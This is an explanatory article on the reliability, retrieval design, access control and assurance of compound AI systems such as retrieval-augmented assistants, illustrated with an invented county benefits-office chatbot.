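# Reliability and assurance of AI systems that combine models with retrieval, guardrails and monitoring

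## What these systems are and what it means for one to be reliable

A compound AI system performs a task using several interacting parts, at least one of which is an AI model. The model is usually a large language model, a statistical program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers combine it with a search step over a store of documents, filters on inputs and outputs, a log, software tools, and often a person who takes over when the software should stop. Many chat assistants, company help desks and government information services are built this way, although the user sees only a text box and an answer.

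The term "compound AI system" dates from February 2024, when Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) published *The shift from models to compound AI systems* on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab's blog. They observed that the best results in AI increasingly came from systems with many components rather than from a model alone. They defined a compound AI system as one that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", such as repeated calls to a model, a search engine or other software. Their colleagues at the software company Databricks had already found that 60% of applications built on language models used some form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection for relevant passages and a language model answers from them. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, credit the essay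 with the term and add that retraining a model does not produce a compound system, because it doesn't connect the model to other components.

### Why developers combine parts

The most common reason to add other components to a model is to give it current information. A model's knowledge stops when its training stops, and an office that changes its rules every April cannot retrain a model each time. With a search step, staff only have to replace the documents. Developers also add a search step to enforce access rules, because it can check a user's permissions before it returns a file. Training blends all its material into one set of parameters, so nobody can then restrict parts of it to certain users. A third reason is control over behaviour. As Zaharia and colleagues point out, training influences a model but can hardly guarantee that it will avoid a given behaviour, while a filter outside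 the model can block unwanted outputs that the model still produces.

Combining components can also reduce cost. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, built a question-answering system that fetched passages for every question, then used a small classifier to send easy questions to a cheap local model and hard ones to a commercial model. It scored 91.2 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, 2.5 points below the commercial model working alone, at 27% lower cost. Without the fetched passages, the gap was 6.1 points. The models were small and are now old, so the exact figures will not carry over to a system built today, but a side result probably will. The best number of passages to fetch was five when the commercial model handled most of the traffic and fifteen when it handled only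 the hardest questions, so retrieval and routing had to be tuned together.

Zaharia and colleagues predicted that better models would still need these other components, and some of their reasons hold up better than others. They argued, for example, that sampling a model many times and testing each sample could raise success on contest programming problems from 30% to perhaps 80%, far more than tripling the training budget would. This argument carries less weight now that models have improved so much. But even a much more capable model has to be given this month's income threshold and told which files the person asking may see. Zaharia and colleagues also acknowledged that a chatbot with a content filter can have security weaknesses that the individual models lack.

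### A running example

Suppose a county benefits office runs an assistant on its website that receives 10,000 messages a week. The office and all its figures are invented, but governments have built similar services, such as the United Kingdom's GOV.UK Chat. A claimant types, "Do I lose my housing support if I start part-time work?" The question passes through seven parts of the system.

1. The input filter checks the message for attacks, sensitive personal data and subjects outside the office's remit, and lets this one through.
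2. The search step compares the question with an index of the office's rules and guidance and returns the twenty passages closest to it in meaning.
3. The reranker, a second and slower sorting step, reorders those passages by relevance, date and authority, so that this year's rule on earnings stands above an old leaflet.
4. The language model receives the question with the top five passages and drafts an answer: earnings above a weekly limit reduce the payment, and the claimant must report the job within ten days.
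5. The output filter compares the draft with the passages and holds it back if, say, the weekly limit in the draft appears in none of them.
6. The log records the question, the passages, the draft, the filters' decisions and the version of each component.
7. The hand-off passes the conversation to a caseworker if the documents do not settle the matter, perhaps because the claimant also receives a disability payment.

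The claimant can receive a wrong answer even if no single part of this chain breaks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant whose search step retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and the wrong repair follows, although no component seems to have failed on its own. An old rule on earnings could reach the claimant through the benefits office in the same way. The claimant therefore depends on the reliability of the whole system, including the caseworker.

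### Capability, reliability, safety and assurance

People often conflate four ideas when they call an AI system "good". Capability is whether the system can do the task at all. Reliability is whether it does the task each time, under stated conditions. Safety is about how bad its failures are. Assurance is what justifies believing claims about the other three.

The gap between capability and reliability can be measured. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, asking each question six times. The questions came in families of four, an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that required four right answers to each of the four questions in a family, sixteen in all.

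If a model answers a question correctly in *c* of *n* runs, the chance that *k* runs drawn from those *n* are all correct is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For example, five correct runs out of six give an accuracy of 83%, but the chance that four runs drawn from those six are all correct is only 5/15, or one in three.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, ran the models without search or tools, and traced 73% of the wrong answers to errors in reading images. Their percentages therefore don't predict how a text assistant in a benefits office would perform. Their more useful finding is that, on average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every run and half from questions that it failed only on some runs. A tester at the office would catch a constant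 error the first time she asked the question, but an intermittent error can pass her test and later reach a claimant.

Two studies differ on how closely reliability follows capability. Kelly and colleagues found that the models with the best single-try scores were, with few exceptions, also the most consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents with tools and the power to act. They repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions and made tools fail on purpose. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on customer-service tasks and hardly any on open-ended research tasks. Most models coped well with failing tools, but many were sensitive to rewording, which is a worry for an office whose claimants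 will ask the same question in many different ways.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the measures. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. This score is useful to an engineer, who can route predictable failures to a human, but consistency doesn't help a claimant who gets the same wrong answer every time. The stricter kind of score, which counts only correct answers, is a better guide for her.

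Safety is separate from reliability. One of the founding assumptions of Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, a standard work on accidents in complex systems, is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". For example, an assistant at the benefits office that sent half of all questions to a caseworker would perform its function poorly but do little harm. An assistant that accurately reproduced the office's guidance would do what its designers required, but if the guidance omitted the duty to report a new job, people would end up owing money. An accuracy figure doesn't capture this harm, because it counts a wrong answer about opening hours the same as one about reporting duties. Rabanser and colleagues measure risk as the probability that a system breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity when it does. They keep this figure out of their overall reliability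 score because a rare disaster may barely change an average.

The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. Under the standard, the more people depend on a system, the stronger those grounds must be. Stroud (2026) writes in *Assurance Cases* that when failure would have serious consequences, interested parties will ask how dependable a claim about dependability is. His everyday example is the British roadworthiness certificate, which names one car, records the mileage and the date of the test, and expires after a year. The certificate gives other people a reason to rely on the car, within limits that they can read, though it does not improve the car itself.

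### What a reliability claim needs

Engineers have long defined reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk framework, adopts this definition. Pan and colleagues, who adapt a whole programme of reliability engineering to AI, reduce it to three things that a reliability claim must have: a definition of failure, stated operating conditions, and evidence. The operating conditions are the users, questions, documents, tools and system version to which the claim applies. The evidence counts only as long as those conditions stay materially the same.

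Suppose the supplier of the benefits assistant advertises it as "95% accurate". Taken at face value, the figure means 500 wrong answers in 10,000 messages, but it may mean something different.

The supplier's figure depends first on what the supplier counted as a failure. Perhaps the assistant declined to answer 200 of 1,000 test questions and got 760 of the other 800 right. Then 95% of its answers were correct, but only 76% of the questions received a correct answer. Researchers count refusals in different ways. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure because their questions are harmless and have definite answers. This choice lowers the strict score of one model, Claude Opus 5.5, from 67.4% to 63.0%. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and abstains or passes the case to a person. Both rules are sensible where they apply,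 but the benefits office would need its own. It would also have to decide whether an answer that is correct about earnings but omits the ten-day deadline counts as a failure.

Operating conditions can change the number just as much. If nine in ten test questions concern opening hours and forms, and the assistant gets 99% of those right, it can reach 95% overall while answering only 59% of the questions about work and benefits correctly. If a change in the law then raises the share of those harder questions from 10% to 30%, overall accuracy drops to 87% even though the system has not changed. This is why NIST asks for test sets that represent the expected use.

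A score of 95 right answers out of 100 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 89% to 98%, or roughly 200 to 1,100 wrong answers a week. Errors in a test can also distort the measured accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service test because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, and measured accuracy was markedly higher on the clean set. A buyer should ask who graded the supplier's answers, which version of the rules they used, and whether anyone asked each question more than once.

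A claim that the office could use would be more detailed, so that a reader could test it and tell when it no longer applies. It might state that the current version of the system, with the documents of 1 March, gives no wrong statement of eligibility, amount or deadline in at least 97% of cases, for questions about work and housing support sent in English through the website. It would add that two benefits specialists graded the answers to 1,000 questions drawn at random from February's messages, and that the claim lapses when the rules, the model or the index change.

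Whether 97% is enough depends on how answers are checked before they take effect. Rabanser and colleagues remark that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant yet unacceptable when it acts alone. A caseworker who reads each draft before it goes out may catch many of the errors, but if the assistant replies directly, every error reaches a claimant. Errors reached the public this way when a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Sensitive settings require even higher reliability because people often ask the assistant about rules they don't know and so can't check its answers. An error can then cause them to lose money, a home or, in immigration matters, their legal status.

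## The data layer and retrieval

The benefits assistant's language model writes each answer from five passages, so the answer depends heavily on which five it receives. The search step and the reranker pick them when the claimant asks a question. They can pick only from an index that staff built earlier by choosing documents, cleaning and labeling them, and cutting them into passages.

### From documents to chunks

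The office has to decide which documents belong in the collection. *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), guidance from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), describes a case very like the invented county's, in which a department builds one assistant for the public and another for its caseworkers. The public assistant uses only information the department has cleared for release. The caseworkers' assistant can also use internal guidance. Neither can reach live case files or personal data. Only authorised owners can add documents, and a log that nobody can alter records what they add.

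Personal data also gets into a collection through ordinary documents. A training manual may use a real claimant's case as a worked example, or an old circular may name the caseworker who wrote it. DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, tells operators to remove or anonymise personal data that the system does not need. It also recommends deleting headers, footers and page numbers and turning each document into continuous text before splitting it up.

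Staff then label each document with its authority (who issued it and whether it is a statute, official guidance or a leaflet) and the dates between which its rules apply. A publication date alone can mislead. A statute from 2012 may still be in force, while a page on an abolished benefit can look new if someone recently corrected a typo. Each chunk needs its own copy of these labels, because from here on the system handles chunks rather than whole documents.

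The simplest way to make chunks is to cut at a fixed length. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), for example, used chunks of 256 words that overlapped by 32, so that a sentence near a cut could still appear whole in one of them. But a fixed cut can still separate a rule from its exception. If one chunk ends with "you keep your housing support if you earn less than the weekly limit" and the next begins with "this does not apply if you also receive a disability payment", an answer based only on the first chunk will be wrong for people who receive that payment.

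The DSK therefore advises that each chunk should contain a complete unit of meaning where possible. Some developers use a language model to decide where to split the text, while GOV.UK Chat splits pages along their headings, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Larger chunks keep more exceptions next to their rules, but also mix subjects, which makes them harder to match to a specific question. Some rules, including many in benefits law, will not fit in any sensible chunk. According to the DSK, the steps of a long if-then argument can belong together logically without being close in meaning, so a search may find one step and miss the others.

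### Searching by meaning and by keyword

An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, usually several hundred, and the index stores this list with the chunk and its labels. When a claimant asks a question, the same model converts it in the same way, and the search looks for the chunks whose numbers are most similar. The model has to suit the language of the documents. The DSK warns that a model without German training may match less relevant chunks to questions about German documents.

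The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a chunk *d*,

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

Here *q* · *d* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and ‖*q*‖ is the length of *q*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Comparing a question with millions of chunks takes time, so large indexes often use a faster search that occasionally misses one of the nearest chunks.

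BM25, the standard method for keyword search, scores a chunk higher the more often it contains the question's words, and gives rare words more weight. It is good at finding form numbers and exact legal terms, which embedding search tends to confuse with similar ones. Embedding search can match a question about a "job" to a chunk about "employment" even when the two share no words. Many systems run both and merge the results.

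Neither keyword search nor embedding search handles dates well. *TimelyRAG* (2026) compares the two on questions whose answers depend on time, using documents that overlap and change. Keyword search scored 0.209 on a measure of retrieval quality and embedding search scored 0.178. Adding the date to the question lowered the scores to 0.149 and 0.135. Filtering the candidates by the known correct dates instead raised them to 0.332 and 0.277. No real system has those dates for every question, but the size of the gain suggests that good date labels are worth the effort.

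### When the closest page is out of date

Suppose the benefits index contains three chunks, and each embedding has three numbers. The question about part-time work becomes (2, 2, 1), which has length 3. A three-year-old leaflet on earnings becomes (6, 3, 2), which has length 7. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 12 + 6 + 2 = 20. Dividing by the product of the lengths gives a cosine similarity of 20/21, or 0.95. The current rule, written in drier language, scores 19/21, or 0.90. The leaflet therefore ranks first, and the claimant reads an old earnings limit.

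A date weight can reverse this order. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, combines similarity and age in one score:

score = α cos(*q*, *d*) + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age / *h*)

The half-life *h* is the number of days it takes the recency part of the score to fall by half, and α sets how heavily similarity is weighted relative to recency. The table uses Grofsky's default α of 0.7 and two half-lives.

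| Chunk | Embedding | Age in days | Cosine similarity | Score, half-life 365 days | Score, half-life 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old leaflet on earnings | (6, 3, 2) | 1,095 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Current rule on earnings | (2, 6, 3) | 182 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Notice about opening hours | (1, 4, 8) | 7 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

With a half-life of a year, the current rule moves to the top. With a half-life of 14 days, which Grofsky chose for computer security logs, last week's notice about opening hours comes first and the current rule comes last. At that half-life, both earnings pages are so old that the date part of their scores is almost zero, so the leaflet again ranks above the current rule on similarity.

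Grofsky's own tests show the same sensitivity. On a large set of login records, the date weight always brought up the newest relevant item when tuned to that collection, but never did at the default setting. On a more varied collection of software vulnerability descriptions, the date weight put the newest relevant item among the first ten results 60% of the time. Sorting the most similar results by date did so 20% of the time, and similarity alone never did. Grofsky searched the whole collection in these tests because, on varied material, the newest relevant item often falls outside the most similar candidates. The benefits assistant passes only the twenty most similar chunks to its reranker, so a date weight in the reranker cannot recover the current rule if it ranks twenty-first or lower.

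Rerankers can also rank outdated text too highly. A reranker reads the question and a chunk together, which is slower than comparing the lists of numbers that represent them but usually more accurate. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and the University of California, Los Angeles, tested 19 rerankers on 7,316 questions about facts that change, such as who coaches a football club. For each question, it supplied one correct passage and fifty wrong ones, mostly taken from old versions of Wikipedia pages or from other parts of the current page, and it attached a date to every passage. When a reranker placed wrong passages above the correct one, between 84% and 98% of those passages were out of date. An ordinary collection would probably give a lower figure, because the study deliberately filled its pools with outdated text. But even with the dates supplied, the rerankers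 often ranked an older, fuller passage above the correct one.

Correcting this can make other results worse. An and colleagues added a date-weighting method from earlier research to their strongest reranker. This raised its score for placing relevant passages near the top from 62 to 78 out of 100 on changing facts, but lowered it from 61 to 40 on stable facts. Rewriting the reranker's instructions worked better, and one version scored 78 on changing facts while staying at 61 on stable ones. However, *When Old Facts Return* (2026) notes that a model told to favour recent statements can still pick the wrong value.

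Date weights that sharply penalize older documents are a poor fit for law. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* includes a baseline that multiplies a document's relevance by 1/2 when it is one year old, 1/16 at two years and 1/512 at three. A statute unchanged for a decade would practically disappear from the search results. A benefits office would do better to record when each rule stops applying and leave expired rules out of ordinary searches. It should still keep those rules, because a claimant who disputes a decision from two years ago needs the rule that applied then.

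### Measuring what the search returns

Two standard measures describe how well a search did on one question. Both look at the first *k* results.

recall at *k* = relevant chunks among the first *k* results / all relevant chunks in the index

precision at *k* = relevant chunks among the first *k* results / *k*

Suppose a full answer about part-time work needs four chunks from the index: the earnings limit, how the payment shrinks, the duty to report a new job and the exception for disability payments. The top five results include all of these except the reporting duty, plus two irrelevant chunks. Recall at 5 is 3/4, or 75%, and precision at 5 is 3/5, or 60%. If all four chunks are among the twenty that the first search returned, recall at 20 is 100% and precision at 20 is 20%. In that case the search found everything and the reranker dropped the reporting duty, so an engineer should look for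 the fault in the reranker.

To calculate recall, someone who knows the rules must go through the index and mark the chunks relevant to each test question. They should mark expired rules as irrelevant, however closely they match the question's wording, because otherwise retrieving an outdated leaflet would count as a success.

Most retrievers return the *k* nearest chunks no matter how far away they are, which can hide a serious failure in which the relevant page is missing from the index. Suppose the county launches a hardship grant on Monday and nobody indexes its page. When a claimant asks about the grant, the search returns twenty chunks about other grants, the reranker passes on the best five, and the log shows a normal request. A dashboard that counts empty results will show none. Recall can't reveal the problem either, because it is undefined (zero divided by zero) when the index contains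 no relevant chunk. If the team writes its test questions from the pages it already has, the tests won't cover the missing page.

The obvious remedy is to set a minimum score, below which the retriever returns nothing and the assistant can decline or hand over. But score scales differ between retrievers and collections, so a cut-off chosen by eye is mostly a guess.

### A statistical certificate for retrieval

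Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing such a cut-off from data, with a known error rate. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich and Volkswagen, applied it to retrieval in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*. They want certificates that an engineer could use in a safety argument.

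The method starts from a calibration set of questions with known answers and known source documents. The retriever fetches the top ten chunks for each question and scores them. Geissler and colleagues then labelled each chunk correct or incorrect. For most of their datasets, a chunk was correct if it came from the right document. For one dataset with long documents, its overlap with the reference answer also had to exceed that of 99% of the chunks from wrong documents.

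The threshold depends only on the scores of the correct chunks. Suppose there are 99 of them and the office accepts an error rate α of 10%. The method sorts their scores and takes the 90th highest as the threshold, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If a new correct chunk comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 gaps above, between and below theirs. In 90 of those gaps it passes. In general, with *n* correct calibration chunks,

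1 − α ≤ P(chunk passes, given that it is correct) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)

This guarantee concerns recall, the probability that a correct chunk passes. Geissler and colleagues write the formula the other way round, as the probability that a chunk is correct given that it has passed. The calibration can't support that version because it doesn't use the scores of incorrect chunks. Suppose 50 chunks are retrieved, 10 correct and 40 not. If nine of the correct ones pass along with 20 of the others, the guarantee is met exactly, yet only 9 of the 29 accepted chunks, or 31%, are correct. The guarantee also covers only correct chunks that the retriever placed in its top ten, so it excludes any that the search missed.

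Geissler and colleagues tested the method on 13 public datasets: Google's Natural Questions and the 12 in RAGBench, which covers subjects such as medicine, contracts, finance and technical support. They took up to 10,000 questions from each dataset, using half for calibration and half for testing. They searched by keyword with BM25 and set α at 10%. They then measured how often at least one chunk passed the threshold, which should happen for about 90% of questions. The figure was close to 90% on most datasets, but it was 76% and 61% on two sets of financial questions because the keyword search often failed to find the right chunk. This check is indirect, because a chunk can pass without being correct.

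The same two datasets show that a bad certificate can make answers worse. The researchers had a small language model, Llama 3 8B, answer the questions with and without the rejected chunks, and a second model judged whether the answers were consistent with the reference. Filtering raised the share of consistent answers from 53% to about 60% on one set of expert questions. It lowered the share from 60% to 50% and from 65% to 50% on the financial questions, and from 78% to 69% on a set about product manuals. It made no difference on Natural Questions. Filtering tended to help where at least 90% of questions had a passing chunk and to hurt where fewer did, so an operator can get some warning by checking that percentage before switching the filter on.

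When Geissler and colleagues added a reranker, it pushed so many incorrect chunks out of the top ten that the diagnostic came out too high, and they left reranking out of their remaining experiments. Their results therefore do not carry over directly to the benefits assistant, which has a reranker, as most serious systems do.

All of this assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration questions together with the live ones would make no statistical difference. For a benefits office, this assumption fails every time the rules change or a news story sends a new group of people to its website. Geissler and colleagues did not test the threshold on changed questions, but they did test a second tool on other datasets. This tool is a classifier that predicts from the model's internal attention whether an answer is consistent with its passages. On the kinds of questions it was trained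 on, it ranked a consistent answer above an inconsistent one up to 77% of the time. Its performance dropped on the other datasets. The researchers suspect that one variant, which also used attention to the question and the system's instructions, had partly learned which subjects tend to produce wrong answers.

*Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025) reports that a conformal filter removed 25% to 55% of retrieved snippets while keeping the promised share of relevant ones, again assuming exchangeability. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that similar filters, which delete doubtful statements from finished answers, were fragile when the data shifted or irrelevant passages were included. Such a certificate no longer holds when its conditions change, so the office would have to recalibrate on recent questions after each April's changes. Between calibrations,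 it could track the share of live questions for which at least one chunk passes the filter, which requires no graded answers, and investigate any sudden fall.

### Prebuilt indexes and live pages

An assistant can also fetch pages when someone asks a question. *RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a store that an organisation builds from curated data and direct access to databases, email servers or the web, where the data may be uncurated.

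Live fetching gives the assistant more current text than a stored index does. If the office rebuilds its index every night and changes a rule at nine in the morning, the assistant, which receives about 1,400 messages a day, will use the old text until the next day. A live fetch picks up the change at once. It is slower, though, because the system has to find the page, download it, split it up and often embed the pieces before the model can begin. It also fails whenever the source website is down.

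A search of a prebuilt index is easier to reconstruct later than a live fetch. Suppose a claimant complains in June about an answer from March. If the office has kept dated copies of its index, a caseworker can run the March search again and see what text the model received. With live fetching, the page may have changed since March, so the office has to log the full text of everything the system fetches.

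The DSK requires operators to check that external sources are lawful to use, suitable and accurate, and says that web search regularly fails these requirements. An office that fetches only from its own website avoids most of this problem. It could also use a prebuilt index to find the right pages and then check whether any of them has changed since the index was last built. This catches edits to indexed pages but misses pages added since then, such as Monday's new page on the hardship grant.

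### Who may see which passage

The county's public assistant can treat every claimant alike because it uses only published text. A version for caseworkers can't treat all its users alike, because a fraud investigator may read files that a front-desk colleague may not. The search step can enforce this difference, but how well it does so depends on the tools that store the documents, according to *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency. The DSK wants each employee to have the right role for the task before the search runs.

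In practice, the user's identity often doesn't reach the database. ISC2's *Secure RAG Pipeline as a Data Access Layer* (2026), an article from a professional association for cybersecurity, describes a flaw that its author keeps finding. The employee logs in to the assistant, but the assistant queries the database through a single service account that can read nearly everything. The database therefore can't apply the different permissions that the organisation believes its staff have.

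Once the database has the user's identity, it can filter by permission before or after the search. Filtering before the search limits it to chunks the user may see, so restricted text never enters the results. This works only if every chunk carries its document's current permissions. If an investigator changes teams on Friday and the index updates its labels on Sunday, she can still search her old team's files on Saturday. Keyword search can also leak a little information. It often measures how rare a word is across the whole collection, so hidden documents can slightly alter the order of the visible ones.

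When a system filters after the search, it searches everything and then removes what the user may not see. By then, restricted text may already have reached a log, a cache or an outside supplier's reranker. The user may also learn something from the missing results. If a front-desk worker searches for a neighbour's name and gets only two of the usual twenty results, she can guess that the other eighteen exist and are restricted. Those eighteen also took places that permitted chunks could have filled, which makes the results worse. For sensitive collections, filtering before the search is the better default, with a second check afterwards to catch outdated labels.

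Separate indexes are even safer where the groups are few and stable. The NCSC-IE scenario therefore keeps public and internal material apart, and its testers try to reach the internal text through the public website. *AI in a nutshell 1*, from Bavaria's data protection commissioner (BayLfD), says that when several organisations share one model, strict separation and the right configuration remove the worry that one will see another's internal information.

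Logs and embeddings need protection as well. A log contains claimants' questions, which may mention an illness or a debt, and copies of the retrieved passages, so anyone who can read the log can see those passages without having permission to open the documents. ANSSI tells operators to include queries and responses when they map their sensitive data. Someone who steals the embeddings and has access to the same embedding model can embed a guess, such as that a named person is under investigation, and check whether anything in the index lies very close to it. The DSK lists attacks that test whether particular data is present among the risks to a RAG system. In the NCSC-IE scenario, the department encrypts the stored embeddings, and when it retires the system, it deletes the embeddings, the index and the logs and verifies that they are gone. If a person has the right to have her data erased,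 the office has to remove it from the index as well as from the original document.

### Faults in the source pages

Better retrieval cannot fix errors that are already in the documents. If the office's current guidance states the wrong earnings limit, a perfect search will rank that page first. Recall and precision will both be high, and the chunk will pass the conformal threshold. The DSK makes operators responsible for checking regularly that their documents are accurate, current and complete.

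Contradictory pages are harder to notice. One page may give claimants ten days to report a new job and another a month, though both are current and official. A rule that ranks statutes above guidance and guidance above leaflets settles some of these conflicts. When two pages have equal standing, the reranker will still put one of them first, and which one may depend on how the claimant words the question. Someone with authority over the rules has to decide which page is right and correct the other.

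Often the answer is not written down. Xu and colleagues point out that in specialised fields some knowledge exists only in experts' heads, such as how to read legal clauses under new legislation. The county's rules may cover part-time work and disability payments separately but not the case of a person with both, although an experienced caseworker knows how the office handles it. The Government Digital Service concluded from its pilots that where published guidance is thin, a partial answer with the gap clearly stated, or no answer, is better than a misleading one. The claimant then needs a caseworker, and the office needs to tell whoever owns the guidance that a page is missing.

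## Writing an answer from retrieved documents

After the reranker picks five passages, the benefits assistant's language model writes an answer from them. It can do this badly even when the passages contain all the necessary information.

### What goes in and what should come out

The software sends the model one long text, the prompt, which contains the office's instructions, the claimant's question and the passages. Each passage has a number and labels for its authority and dates. Without the dates, the model may have no way to tell a current rule from an expired leaflet. The instructions usually tell the model to use only the passages, to cite one after each statement, and to abstain if the answer isn't there.

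The model should then return either an answer with citations or an abstention in a form that software can recognise. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) used a very short prompt of this kind, which asked for a brief answer based only on the context, or the marker NOT_FOUND if the context did not contain an answer. A fixed marker lets the system start the hand-off to a caseworker automatically, which is harder if the model words each abstention differently. Such instructions influence the model but do not guarantee that it will use only the context, because it can still draw on what it learned in training.

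### Grounded, correct and complete

An answer is grounded if the retrieved passages support it and correct if it matches the rules in force. Some answers are both, some are only one, and some are neither, though people often treat the two properties as the same. The examples below concern the claimant's duty to report a new job within ten days.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The model repeats the ten-day deadline from the current rule. | The model repeats a one-month deadline from an expired leaflet. |
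| **Ungrounded** | No passage mentions a deadline. The model writes "ten days" from memory and happens to be right. | No passage mentions a deadline. The model writes "fourteen days", which is another county's rule. |

Checking the answer against its passages won't catch the incorrect one-month deadline, because the leaflet contains it. Only someone who knows the current rule can catch the error, which has to be fixed in the index. A grader will mark the ungrounded "ten days" correct, but the claimant can't verify it, and the model may keep writing it after the office changes the deadline.

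An answer also has to be complete. If the assistant states the earnings limit accurately but leaves out the exception for disability payments, the answer is grounded and correct but misleads a claimant who receives those payments. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries rated answers from OpenEvidence, a search assistant for doctors. They judged about 88% of the answers completely or almost entirely accurate, but scored comprehensiveness lower, at 73%. The study was small, with 80 evaluations, but a much larger one, described below, found that omissions were the main source of serious errors.

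### When more passages make the answer worse

Giving the model more passages can reduce omissions, but it also brings in more irrelevant text. Muthyam tested this tradeoff in June 2026 by running one RAG pipeline 56 times on the same 500 questions, retrieving from a collection of 20,958 paragraphs. In 32 runs, he varied the chunk size, the number of chunks retrieved and whether a reranker was on. In another 12, he replaced some retrieved chunks with random ones. The last 12 runs repeated four configurations with three random seeds each.

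The table shows averages from the first 32 runs.

| Chunks retrieved | Right source among them | Answer present in the prompt | Answer exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% |

Retrieval improved with every added chunk, but the answers got worse after the third. With five chunks, the prompt contained the answer for 79.6% of questions, but the model gave it exactly for only 36.7%. So for at least 42.9% of questions, the prompt contained the answer and the model did not reproduce it exactly. The worst case was with chunks of 120 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), where going from three chunks to five raised the share of prompts containing the answer from 77% to 82% but cut exact answers from 50% to 20%.

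The size of that drop is probably a poor guide to current systems. The model, FLAN-T5-base, is small and old, and the pipeline cut every prompt at 512 tokens. The question came after the passages, so the cut may have removed it from some of the longest prompts. Muthyam mentions truncation as a possible cause of the drop. Today's models accept far longer prompts, but an office still has to find its own best number of passages by testing the finished answers, because choosing by recall alone would always mean retrieving more passages.

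As the chance of replacing each chunk with a random one rose from 10% to 30%, the share of questions with the right source among the results fell gradually from 71% to 56%, and the share with exact answers fell from 42% to 34%. Random chunks are a mild test, because a paragraph about an unrelated subject is easier to ignore than last year's rule on the same subject.

Results varied little between repeated runs. With a 20% chance of replacement, the standard deviation of the exact-answer rate was 0.6 percentage points for two small chunks and 1.4 points for five large ones. However, Muthyam set the model to always produce the same output for the same prompt, so the seeds changed only which chunks were replaced. Many deployed assistants also vary their wording when given the same prompt, which these runs don't measure.

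Muthyam's most useful practice is recording where each failure began, because an engineer who sees only the final score might replace the model when the fault lies earlier in the pipeline. The pipeline discarded very short leftover pieces of text, which removed 23 of the 500 answers before any search when chunks were 80 tokens long, and three when they were 140.

### Conflicting passages, added facts and bad citations

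Passages can also contradict each other. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) gave models an earlier clinical recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, each with its year, and asked which recommendation now applied. The models often failed to update correctly, so dates in the prompt are necessary but not enough. Dates also can't resolve a conflict between two current pages, such as when one gives a claimant ten days to report a job and the other gives her a month. A careful assistant would tell her that the pages disagree, that reporting within ten days satisfies both, and that a caseworker can confirm the rule.

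Sometimes the model ignores the retrieved passages. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) gave systems noisy passages and asked them scientific questions. GPT-5.5 produced the most relevant answers, scoring 0.756, but scored only 0.417 on whether the cited documents supported what it wrote. The paper concluded that the frontier models had answered mostly from training. A pipeline built to check and correct citations scored 0.758 on citation support, although its corrective steps did not make a statistically significant difference. A very capable model may be more prone to this fault than a weak one, because its own knowledge is usually good enough to produce a convincing answer. This is a risk with questions about a county's benefit rules, which may have changed since the model was trained.

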